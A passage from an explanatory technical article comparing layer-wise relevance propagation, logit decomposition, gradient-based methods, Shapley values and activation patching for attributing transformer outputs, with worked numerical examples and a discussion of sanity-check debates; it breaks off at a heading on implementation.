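# Relevance propagation and logit decomposition for explaining transformer outputs, compared with attention-based analysis

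## What it means to divide a transformer's output among its parts

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. Attribution methods divide one such score among the tokens of the prompt or the parts of the network that processed them. Two families of these methods use the network's own arithmetic. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it backwards through the network, with a rule for each kind of layer. Logit decomposition writes the score as a sum of what the layers added. Many people also look at attention weights, the numbers the model uses to mix information between tokens, but these do not divide up any particular output.

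In a linear model, each input's share of the output is its value times its coefficient. A transformer is not linear, and the methods differ mostly in how they handle its nonlinear operations.

### One pass through the network

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the forward pass of decoder-only models, such as GPT and Llama, in which each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. The embedding is the initial value of that position's residual stream, a vector to which every later block adds its output. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out.

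Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For position i, a head multiplies the stream by trained matrices to get a query qᵢ, and does the same at every position j up to i to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It then computes

- a score for each j: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key;
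- a weight for each j, by the softmax function: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), so that the weights are positive and sum to one;
- the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, which one more matrix maps back into the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which tokens an attention head draws on, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it carries over from them. A token can therefore influence a head through the value it supplies and through its key, which takes attention weight away from other tokens.

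The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a non-linear activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The activation function's outputs are the neurons. The MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation.

Before each block, current models also normalise the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a trained scale γ and shift β: ((z − μ)/σ) · γ + β. RMSNorm, which Meta's Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The division is non-linear because σ depends on every entry of the vector. But if we treat σ as a constant, the whole operation becomes a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector.

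After the last layer the model takes the stream at the final position and forms its dot product with an unembedding vector uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. The result is the logit of t, its raw score. A softmax over all the logits turns them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the dot product is linear, the logit is a sum too (with the factor of the final normalisation held constant):

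logit(t) = embedding · uₜ + Σ (head outputs) · uₜ + Σ (MLP outputs) · uₜ

Logit decomposition starts from the fact that every term belongs to one component. Each term includes only what its component adds directly. A head in layer 3 also changes what later layers compute, but its term leaves out that indirect effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates direct and indirect effects by experiment. Swapping a component's output in the stream just before the final normalisation gives its direct effect, and subtracting this from the total effect of the swap gives the indirect effect.

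### Which number to explain, and what to share it among

The logit of the predicted token is the obvious number to explain, but logits have no absolute scale. As Ferrando and colleagues mention in a footnote, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A component that raises all logits by 5 would therefore get a share of 5 without affecting the prediction.

A logit difference, the logit of one token minus that of another, removes this problem because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. It also narrows the question to why the model favors one token over the other. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which OpenAI's GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods tend to give most of the credit to the last token before the prediction.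 Here that token is "from", which does rule out verbs without "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other "-ing" verbs. The contrastive version highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking". Yin and Neubig also tested both versions on GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, using sentence pairs in which known words determine the correct grammar. The contrastive versions matched those words better overall, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores.

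The result then depends on which alternative the output is compared with. For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options, because a component may help the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. Measuring probabilities instead of logits can also change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL that replaced MLP outputs during a run. The MLPs at the last token of the sentence's subject looked considerably more important when the metric was probability than when it was logit difference.

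Input attribution divides the number among the tokens of the prompt, while component attribution divides it among attention heads, MLPs, neurons or whole layers. The same method can often do both, but the results are not interchangeable, because a token typically contributes to the output through many heads, each of which typically combines information from many tokens.

### Conservation

LRP comes from image recognition, where Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to know how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output f(x). They gave each unit d in each layer l a relevance R and required the total to stay the same from layer to layer:

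f(x) = … = Σ R(layer l+1) = Σ R(layer l) = … = Σ R(input)

This requirement is conservation. Positive relevance stands for evidence in favour of the explained output and negative relevance for evidence against it.

Bach and colleagues show that conservation guarantees neither a unique division of the output nor a sensible one. For example, a linear classifier whose two inputs add 3 and −1 has an output of 2. One rule divides this output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, giving 1.5 and 0.5. Another assigns each input its own term, 3 and −1. Both divisions sum to 2, but under the first rule the second input seems to raise the output when it actually lowers it. A unique and sensible division therefore depends on the further rules one adds.

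In practice, the input tokens' shares of relevance may also fail to add up to the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that bias terms, the constants that many layers add, absorb part of the relevance. The shares add up exactly only if one sets all biases to zero, so doing this is a convenient way to check an implementation.

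Interpreting the shares also depends on what an output of zero means. Bach and colleagues chose classifiers for which f(x) = 0 is the point of greatest uncertainty, so the shares explain how far the output is from that point. In a language model, a logit difference of zero has a similar meaning because the two tokens are then equally likely, but a single logit of zero does not. This is another reason to divide the logit difference rather than a single logit.

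### Gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an input gives the rate at which the output would change under a tiny change in that input. Gradient×input multiplies the two:

Rᵢ = ∇ᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and the dot product adds up its entries. For a linear function without a constant term, this division is exact. For a transformer, it is a first-order approximation around the actual input, and the shares need not sum to the logit. The approximation can fail badly where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the function's only input gets no credit.

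Their remedy, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline input x′ (for text, often embeddings of zero) and collects gradients along the straight line from there to x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, which gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. In general, the shares sum to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it is conservation measured from a baseline. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations. It satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP does not have this property. Arras and colleagues object that the baseline is a free choice that strongly affects the result, and that there is usually no ground truth for choosing it.

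### Removal and replacement

Leave-one-out drops the calculus and runs the model again without the input in question:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units, and scored each by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. For example, erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" helped their sentiment classifier.

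Leave-one-out measures a real change in the model's output, but the changes do not have to add up to anything. If two words are each sufficient for the prediction, removing either one changes nothing and both get zero. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each input brings:

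φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S runs over all subsets of the n inputs that leave out i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that only this formula meets three conditions. The shares plus a constant for the case with no inputs sum to the output, absent inputs get a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem assumes that f(S), the model's output when the inputs outside S are missing, is known. Lundberg and Lee use the expected output given the remaining inputs and approximate it, for instance by assuming that the inputs are independent.

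Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, have a uniqueness theorem (they are the only method based on a single path that treats symmetric inputs alike), but the two methods can still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. Shapley values give ½ to each input. Leave-one-out, with zero as the replacement, gives 1 to each, for a total of twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the first two methods, concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

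The usual experiment on components is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in". Copying one MLP's output from the corrupted run into the clean run shows how far this change moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching in this direction tests whether a component is necessary, while copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If an output needs both A and B, the necessity test finds each of them and the sufficiency test finds neither. If either A or B is enough, the results are reversed.

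### A small attention head

The differences are easiest to follow in a case small enough to do by hand. Let the final position of a prompt attend to two tokens, a and b, through one head with one-dimensional queries and keys. The query times the key of a gives a score of ln 4, about 1.39. The key of b is zero, and so is its score. Exponentiating gives 4 and 1, hence weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The values are 1 for a and 6 for b, and the head outputs

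0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.

Suppose we want to explain this output of 2. The attention weight on a is four times the weight on b, but b contributes more of the output.

If we delete a, the softmax gives all its weight to b, so b's weight rises from 0.2 to 1 and the output rises from 2 to 6. The leave-one-out value of a is therefore 2 − 6 = −4. Deleting b leaves an output of 1, so the leave-one-out value of b is 2 − 1 = +1. Token a supplies a positive part of the output, but its presence also lowers the output because it takes weight away from b.

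*Removal* can also have the narrower meaning of setting only a token's value vector to zero and leaving the attention weights unchanged. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces this method as Value Zeroing. It argues that taking a token out of the input is a poor way to study how a layer mixes information, because doing so changes the queries and keys, and with them the attention weights. Value Zeroing then measures how far the layer's output vector has turned, but the simple change in output is enough here. Yin and Neubig use a third option, which sets the token's whole embedding to zero. In a head without biases, the token then stays in the softmax with a score of 0 and a value of 0.

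| What one removes | Output without a | Value for a | Output without b | Value for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token, with weights renormalised | 6 | −4 | 1 | +1 | −3 |
| The token's embedding, set to zero | 3 | −1 | 0.8 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Only the value vector, with weights kept | 1.2 | +0.8 | 0.8 | +1.2 | +2 |

Only the last row conserves the output. Shapley values also conserve it, so conservation doesn't prove that the last row is the right division. If the head outputs 0 with no tokens, averaging each token's effect over the two orders of adding a and b gives Shapley values of −1.5 for a and +3.5 for b, which sum to 2.

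All of these figures are correct. The 0.8 is what a added under the attention weights the head actually used, while the −4 is the difference a's presence made, including the effect of the weight it drew away from b. "Contribution" can mean either, and a method that treats attention weights as constants measures the first.

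## The basic rules of layer-wise relevance propagation

The basic rules of LRP determine how a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, which conservation alone does not specify. These rules cover linear layers and activation functions, while attention and normalisation need separate rules.

### Shares in proportion to contributions

Let neuron j receive inputs with activations aᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ. Each input contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the neuron's total is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. Bach and colleagues describe the backward pass as messages that each neuron sends to its inputs. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, and the messages it sends on must add up to the same amount. Their basic message is

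R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Under this rule, an input that supplied 30% of the neuron's total gets 30% of the neuron's relevance. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total, the input receives relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's. The formula contains no derivatives, so it also works for non-differentiable activation functions.

An activation function takes one number and returns one number, so all the relevance of its output goes to its input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) call this the identity rule in *AttnLRP*. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero. A neuron whose output is zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it has no relevance to pass on.

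The bias is part of zⱼ but belongs to no input. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the bias is 4 and the neuron's relevance is 8, then the inputs get 3 and 1 and the bias gets the other 4. Bach and colleagues treat the bias as one more input with a constant activation of 1, so the relevance still adds up if the bias's share is counted, but half of it here does not reach the layer below. One could instead split the bias's share equally between the inputs, which gives 5 and 3, or leave the bias out of the total, which gives 6 and 2.

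Achtibat and colleagues warn against both repairs. An equal split can give relevance to an input whose activation is zero, and one layer further down that zero becomes the denominator and the shares explode. Leaving the bias out can reverse the signs of the shares. Suppose the contributions are 1 and −2, the bias is 3, and the total and the relevance are both 2. With the bias included, the inputs get 1 and −2. Without it, the denominator is −1 and they get −2 and 4, so the input that raised the total now seems to have lowered it.

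### When the plain rule equals gradient×input

In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which passes on only the largest of several values), the plain rule gives the same result as gradient×input. At the output, a neuron's relevance is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it, Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, because the gradient there is 1. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so if this relation holds for neuron j, its message to input i is (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. Summing over all the neurons that i feeds gives aᵢ times Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, which is the gradient with respect to aᵢ. The relation therefore also holds one layer down, and so on to the input.

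The equality does not hold for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses. The identity rule in effect replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. When the input total is 1, the ratio is about 0.84 and the slope is about 1.08. When the total is −1, the ratio is about 0.16 and the slope is about −0.08, so the two methods give opposite signs.

### When contributions nearly cancel

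The plain rule can assign very large relevances to inputs when zⱼ is close to zero. For example, if a neuron with relevance 1 has two inputs that contribute 5 and −4.9, then zⱼ is 0.1, and the rule gives the inputs relevances of 5/0.1 = 50 and −4.9/0.1 = −49. These sum to 1, but each is about fifty times the neuron's own relevance in magnitude.

The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

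R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The γ rule gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the total. For a positive total, writing z⁺ for a contribution if it is positive and for zero otherwise,

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 1, the first input gets (5 + 5)/(0.1 + 5), or about 1.96, and the second gets −4.9/5.1, or about −0.96. As γ approaches infinity, the negative contributions drop out, leaving the z⁺ rule. The older αβ rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 also gives the z⁺ rule.

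| Rule | Share of the input at 5 | Share of the input at −4.9 | Sum | First share if −4.9 becomes −4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | −49 | 1 | 25 |
| ε = 0.1 | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| γ = 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 1 | 1.92 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain rule preserves both the total relevance and the ratio between the inputs' shares, but a 2% change in one contribution halves the shares. The ε rule keeps the ratio but loses some of the total. With ε = 0.1, the neuron in the example loses half its relevance, while one whose contributions sum to 10 loses about 1%, so the rule mainly reduces the relevance of neurons whose inputs almost cancel. The γ rule preserves the total, but it treats the contributions as if they were 10 and −4.9, which halves the opposing input's importance relative to the other input. The z⁺ rule gives the opposing input no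 relevance.

If the layers above also follow the plain rule and use ReLUs, a relevance of 1 on a neuron whose output is 0.1 means that the final score changes ten times as fast as the neuron's output. The plain rule's shares of 50 and −49 are the contributions multiplied by this gradient of 10, so their size reflects the network's gradient and not only the division by a small number. Noise in plain-rule heatmaps is therefore noise in the gradient.

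### Why vision transformers and language models get different rules

In deep networks, the gradient can change so erratically between similar inputs that it looks like noise, which is called gradient shattering. Achtibat and colleagues found this effect pronounced in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but saw no visible noise in the attributions of language models. They therefore use the γ rule in the convolutional and MLP layers of vision transformers and the ε rule in language models, with an ε so small that it only prevents division by zero. They hypothesize that the discrete nature of text explains why the two kinds of model differ.

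Their evidence for the γ rule in vision is strong. They tested CP-LRP, a variant of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They removed parts of each image, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the relevance scores better predict which parts matter. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε rule and 6.06 with the γ rule, while a random order scored 0.01.

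There is less evidence for preferring the ε rule in language models. Arras and colleagues also note that it works well there, but the main comparison in *AttnLRP* includes no γ scores for language models, so it cannot show that γ would do worse. The ε rule's practical advantage is that it needs no tuning, whereas γ has to suit the model and the dataset. For images, the γ rule is not always better. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports pixel-removal tests in which the ε rule did best on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and the γ rule did best on the deeper ResNet-50.

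### A Taylor expansion at every neuron

The early rules were largely heuristic. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a principle behind them in the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at a chosen point. If that point x̃ is a root, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the output divides among the inputs:

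f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

In their example of a network that detects buildings, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and everything else unchanged. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, so only those pixels get relevance. For a whole network, however, finding the nearest root takes a slow search that may fail, and the shares need not sum to the output because the approximation leaves out higher-order terms. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this hard problem with many easy ones by making a separate expansion for each neuron.

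The choice of root determines the rule. Suppose the neuron with contributions 5 and −4.9 has a ReLU and no bias, so it outputs 0.1. Setting both inputs to zero gives one root. The inputs then account for 5 and −4.9 of the change in output, which scale to 50 and −49 for a relevance of 1, as under the plain rule. Shrinking only the first input until it contributes 4.9 gives another root. The first input then accounts for the whole change and gets all the relevance, as under the z⁺ rule. This second root is much closer to the actual input, so it is the more natural choice for a local approximation.

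The Taylor view shows what each rule compares the neuron with, but not which rule is right. Montavon and colleagues also require relevance to be non-negative, and acknowledge that this assumes the model has detected no contradictory evidence. This assumption is reasonable for a detector that reports how much of an object is present, but it suits a logit difference poorly, because the explanation should also show which tokens favoured the alternative.

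Achtibat and colleagues allow any reference point, not only a root. They expand each layer around that point and assign both the constant part and the approximation error to a bias term, which absorbs relevance as an ordinary bias does. A linear layer has no approximation error, so any point leads to the ε rule. Expanding a non-linear layer at its actual input makes each input's contribution to the layer's output its value times the local slope, which is gradient×input for that layer alone.

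### Do the heatmaps depend on the later layers?

The later layers of a classifier distinguish between classes, so an explanation of its decision should change when those layers do. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output and moving towards the input, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same heatmap even though the network's output had changed.

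In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the same failure in several LRP rules to the multiplication of non-negative numbers. Under the z⁺ rule, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in non-negative fractions, which sum to one if there are no biases. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B, where A passes 0.7 of its relevance to the A below it and 0.3 to the B, while B passes 0.4 to the A and 0.6 to the B. After five layers, A holds 57.2% of the relevance if it all started at A and 57.0% if it all started at B, so the starting point has almost no effect on where the relevance ends up.

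Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, so every starting vector produces the same pattern at a different scale. Heatmaps are usually rescaled for display, so the choice of class to explain then makes no visible difference. Negative shares can prevent this. For example, if each layer has two units, A and B, and A passes 2 times its relevance to the A below and −1 times to the B below, while B does the reverse, then a relevance of 1 that starts at A becomes 122 at A and −121 at B after five layers. If it starts at B, the two values are swapped. The starting point now strongly affects the result, but these large, cancelling values also make plain-rule heatmaps noisy.

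Their experiments used 200 ImageNet images. On VGG-16, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture of both animals. They also replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors and passed these back to the input. For most of the modified rules, vectors that began in unrelated directions ended up nearly parallel.

The methods that failed include deep Taylor decomposition, guided backpropagation and the αβ rule at its usual settings. At α = 2 and β = 1, some shares are negative, so the theorem does not apply, but the heatmaps still converged. Much larger values of α and β prevented convergence and produced noisy maps. Using the plain rule for the last, fully connected layers and the αβ rule for the rest helped only partly on VGG-16 and did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

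The plain rule passed, as expected, because it is equivalent to gradient×input in these networks. So did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. The γ rule can also pass on negative shares, so the theorem does not apply to it, but with a very large γ it must share the weakness of the z⁺ rule. For language models, LRP normally uses a tiny ε and so stays close to the plain rule, which makes this criticism much weaker than it is for the image classifiers Sixt and colleagues were addressing.

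Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to create LRP, defended the rules in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They blurred the image regions to which each method assigned the highest relevance, and found that several LRP variants and guided backpropagation identified the regions that mattered to the classifier much better than the gradient, gradient×input or integrated gradients did. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below those gradient methods.

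They give two reasons for the discrepancy. First, change is usually measured by structural similarity, which compares two images patch by patch and partly depends on the covariance between them. Random noise has a covariance near zero, so a method that produces pure noise gets an excellent result. Second, randomising the later layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Pixels that the early layers ignore remain irrelevant whatever the later layers do, and strongly active features are likely to keep contributing strongly. ResNet-34 has skip connections that carry activations past each block, much as the residual stream does in a transformer. Randomising one of its layers left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should not change much.

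Binder and colleagues concede that explanations should respond to the model's parameters. They accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass. Their objection applies to ranking but not to the comparison of the cat and the spaniel, which didn't involve randomising the network. A method can also do well on blurring tests while being insensitive to class. Sixt and colleagues point out that most ImageNet pictures contain a single object, so a method that highlights this object whatever the class will often find the right region.

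The argument continued in 2025, when *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* proposed that such heatmaps show the input information a model used rather than score the inputs. This would explain why they look plausible but barely change when the model's weights change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists failed sanity checks as the typical fault of modified backpropagation, with guided backpropagation as its example.

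### The rules as strategies in a game

*Playing the Network Backward* describes gradients and the αβ rules in the same terms. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who proved that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game. Play starts at the output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is may stop or continue, and the turn passes to the opponent when play follows a connection with a negative weight. Repeated play traces many paths through the network. An input's attribution is the weighted number of paths that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the number that reach it on the opponent's.

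For the gradient, the sizes of the weights determine where a path goes next, and the players decide only whether to stop. For the αβ rule, the players choose the route, with probabilities proportional to activation times weight. The parameters α and β set how much paths through positive and negative weights count, and β = 0 removes the opponent's influence. The stabiliser ε adds an exit, which players take more often when a neuron receives little input. This version applies ε to the positive and negative sums separately, so the neuron with contributions 5 and −4.9 would lose only about 2% from each at ε = 0.1, compared with half its relevance under the ordinary ε rule.

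The game also gives a new view of the randomisation dispute, because a heatmap records only where paths end, and different sets of paths can end in the same places. *Playing the Network Backward* measures how far the paths themselves change when the weights are randomised. The distance rose sharply with the first randomised layer and soon levelled off near the value for fully random networks. Yet on ViT-B/16, the heatmaps from the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after full randomisation. The backward calculation depends on the learned weights, but adding up the paths removes much of that dependence. The paper acknowledges that the heatmaps still fail the test, and someone who sees only the heatmap cannot use the information in the paths.

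These theorems cover gradients and the αβ family in ReLU networks. They do not extend to the γ rule, and they apply to a transformer only if its attention weights, normalisation statistics and GELU ratios stay fixed at their values for the given input.

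## Keeping attention weights and normalisation fixed

The basic LRP rules assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Attention and normalisation break this assumption because the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation depend on the input. CP-LRP treats both as constants when explaining a given input, which makes the two operations linear, so the basic rules apply.

### Earlier attempts to divide a product

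Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied LRP to a recurrent Chinese-to-English translation network with attention to measure how much each source word and each previously translated word contributed to the network's hidden states. In one faulty translation that kept repeating "the history of", LRP attributed a repeated "history" partly to the English word "the" just before it. The attention weights could not show this because, in that model, they covered only the Chinese sentence.

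Such networks multiply activations, for instance when a gate scales a signal. Ding and colleagues split the relevance of a product u₁u₂ between its factors in proportion to their values, so that u₁ received u₁/(u₁ + u₂) of it. But the factors do not add up to the product, and their sum can be close to zero when the product is not. If the factors are 0.8 and −0.79, the product is −0.632, but the factors receive 80 and −79 times its relevance.

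Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, adopted these rules to rank the attention heads in the encoder of a translation transformer. They stopped the backward pass at the layer they were studying and rescaled the relevance across its heads. The ranking singled out a few heads per layer, but rescaling hides any relevance that the rules created or lost during the backward pass.

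In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf report that their propagation method became numerically unstable at skip connections and failed to conserve relevance where attention multiplies two matrices of activations. They rescaled the relevance scores to restore the totals. Arras and colleagues object that this enforces conservation artificially after the propagation rules have failed to provide it.

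### Where gradient×input loses relevance in attention

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the source of the trouble by starting from gradient×input. By the chain rule, gradient×input is itself a way of passing relevance back through a layer with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

One can therefore check conservation separately for each part of the network. The gradient×input shares of a function always add up to the rate at which its output changes when all the inputs grow by the same percentage. If a linear layer has no bias, its output is proportional to its inputs, so the shares add up to the output. In an attention head, however, larger inputs also change the attention weights.

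Take a head with scores sᵢ, weights pᵢ, one-dimensional values vᵢ and output y = Σ pᵢvᵢ. The derivative of the output with respect to a score is pᵢ(vᵢ − y), so the key of token i receives pᵢ(vᵢ − y)sᵢ. Summed over the tokens, this is the covariance between scores and values, with each token weighted by its attention weight:

Cov(s, v) = Σ pᵢsᵢvᵢ − (Σ pᵢsᵢ)(Σ pᵢvᵢ)

The query affects every score, and it receives the same sum again. A score is the product of a query and a key, and gradient×input gives the full effect of the product to each factor. Adding the part that flows through the values gives the conservation equation of Ali and colleagues:

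Σ R(inputs) = R(y) + 2 · Cov(s, v) · ∂f/∂y

They state it for scores and inputs that average zero, but the general equation in their appendix gives the same result without that assumption, because each of its two extra terms is already a covariance.

In the small attention head described earlier, tokens a and b have scores of 1.39 and 0, weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and values of 1 and 6. Gradient×input gives:

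| Route | a | b | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the value | 0.8 | 1.2 | none |
| Through the score | −1.11 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Total | −0.31 | 1.2 | −1.11 |

The totals sum to −0.22, although the head's output is 2. The covariance (−1.11) is negative because the head attends mostly to the token with the smaller value.

The split of relevance between the tokens is no more reliable than the sum. Subtracting the same amount from both scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. If a's score were 0 and b's were −1.39, the weights would still be 0.8 and 0.2 and the output would still be 2. But a would receive 0.8 and b 0.09, which reverses their order.

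The covariance is zero if all the scores are equal or if one token receives all the attention. The error therefore differs between heads, and Ali and colleagues point out that gradient×input may overrepresent some heads in an explanation and underrepresent others.

### Where it disappears in normalisation

For the core of LayerNorm, before the trained scale and shift, Ali and colleagues derive

Σ R(x) = ε/(ε + Var(x)) · Σ R(y)

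Here ε is the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, not the stabiliser in the ε rule. Its default is 10⁻⁵ in PyTorch, the library that runs most of these models, so if the variance is 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains. Doubling the residual stream also doubles its standard deviation, so scaling all the inputs by the same factor hardly changes the normalised output, and their shares must add up to almost zero.

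RMSNorm has the same property and is easier to illustrate. Suppose the stream has two entries, 3 and 4, and we want to explain the first normalised entry. The root mean square is 3.54, so the normalised entry is 3/3.54, or 0.85. Gradient×input gives 0.54 to the first entry and −0.54 to the second. The negative share reflects a real effect, since a larger second entry would increase the divisor and shrink the result. But the two shares sum to zero instead of 0.85.

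The normalisation just before the logits makes the gradient×input shares of the final residual stream sum to nearly zero, whether the logit is 2 or 20.

### The two rules of CP-LRP

Once the attention weights are constants, a head is a linear layer that maps the vectors xᵢ at the positions it reads to a vector yⱼ at each position it writes to. The plain rule then gives, for each entry of these vectors,

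R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢpᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the weight that position j puts on position i. The value and output matrices are ordinary linear layers, so the basic rules already cover them. In the small head, a receives 0.8 and b receives 1.2, which sum to the output of 2. Setting each token's value vector to zero with the weights unchanged gave the same two numbers.

For LayerNorm, the constant is the factor 1/σ. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, a linear operation in which input i enters output j with weight 1 − 1/N if i = j and −1/N otherwise. N is the number of entries that LayerNorm averages. (Ali and colleagues describe it as the number of tokens, whereas language models average over the entries of one position's vector, but the algebra is the same.) Writing δᵢⱼ for 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, the plain rule becomes

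R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / (xⱼ − μ) · R(yⱼ)

The factor 1/σ has cancelled out. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so each entry keeps the relevance of its normalised version. In the example above, the first entry receives all of the 0.85 and the second receives nothing.

The attention rule has a precedent in LRP for LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what information they keep. The earlier rule, which Arras and colleagues call signal-take-all, treats the gate in each product as a constant and gives all the relevance to the signal that the gate scales. CP-LRP applies this rule with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal.

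### Implementation by detaching

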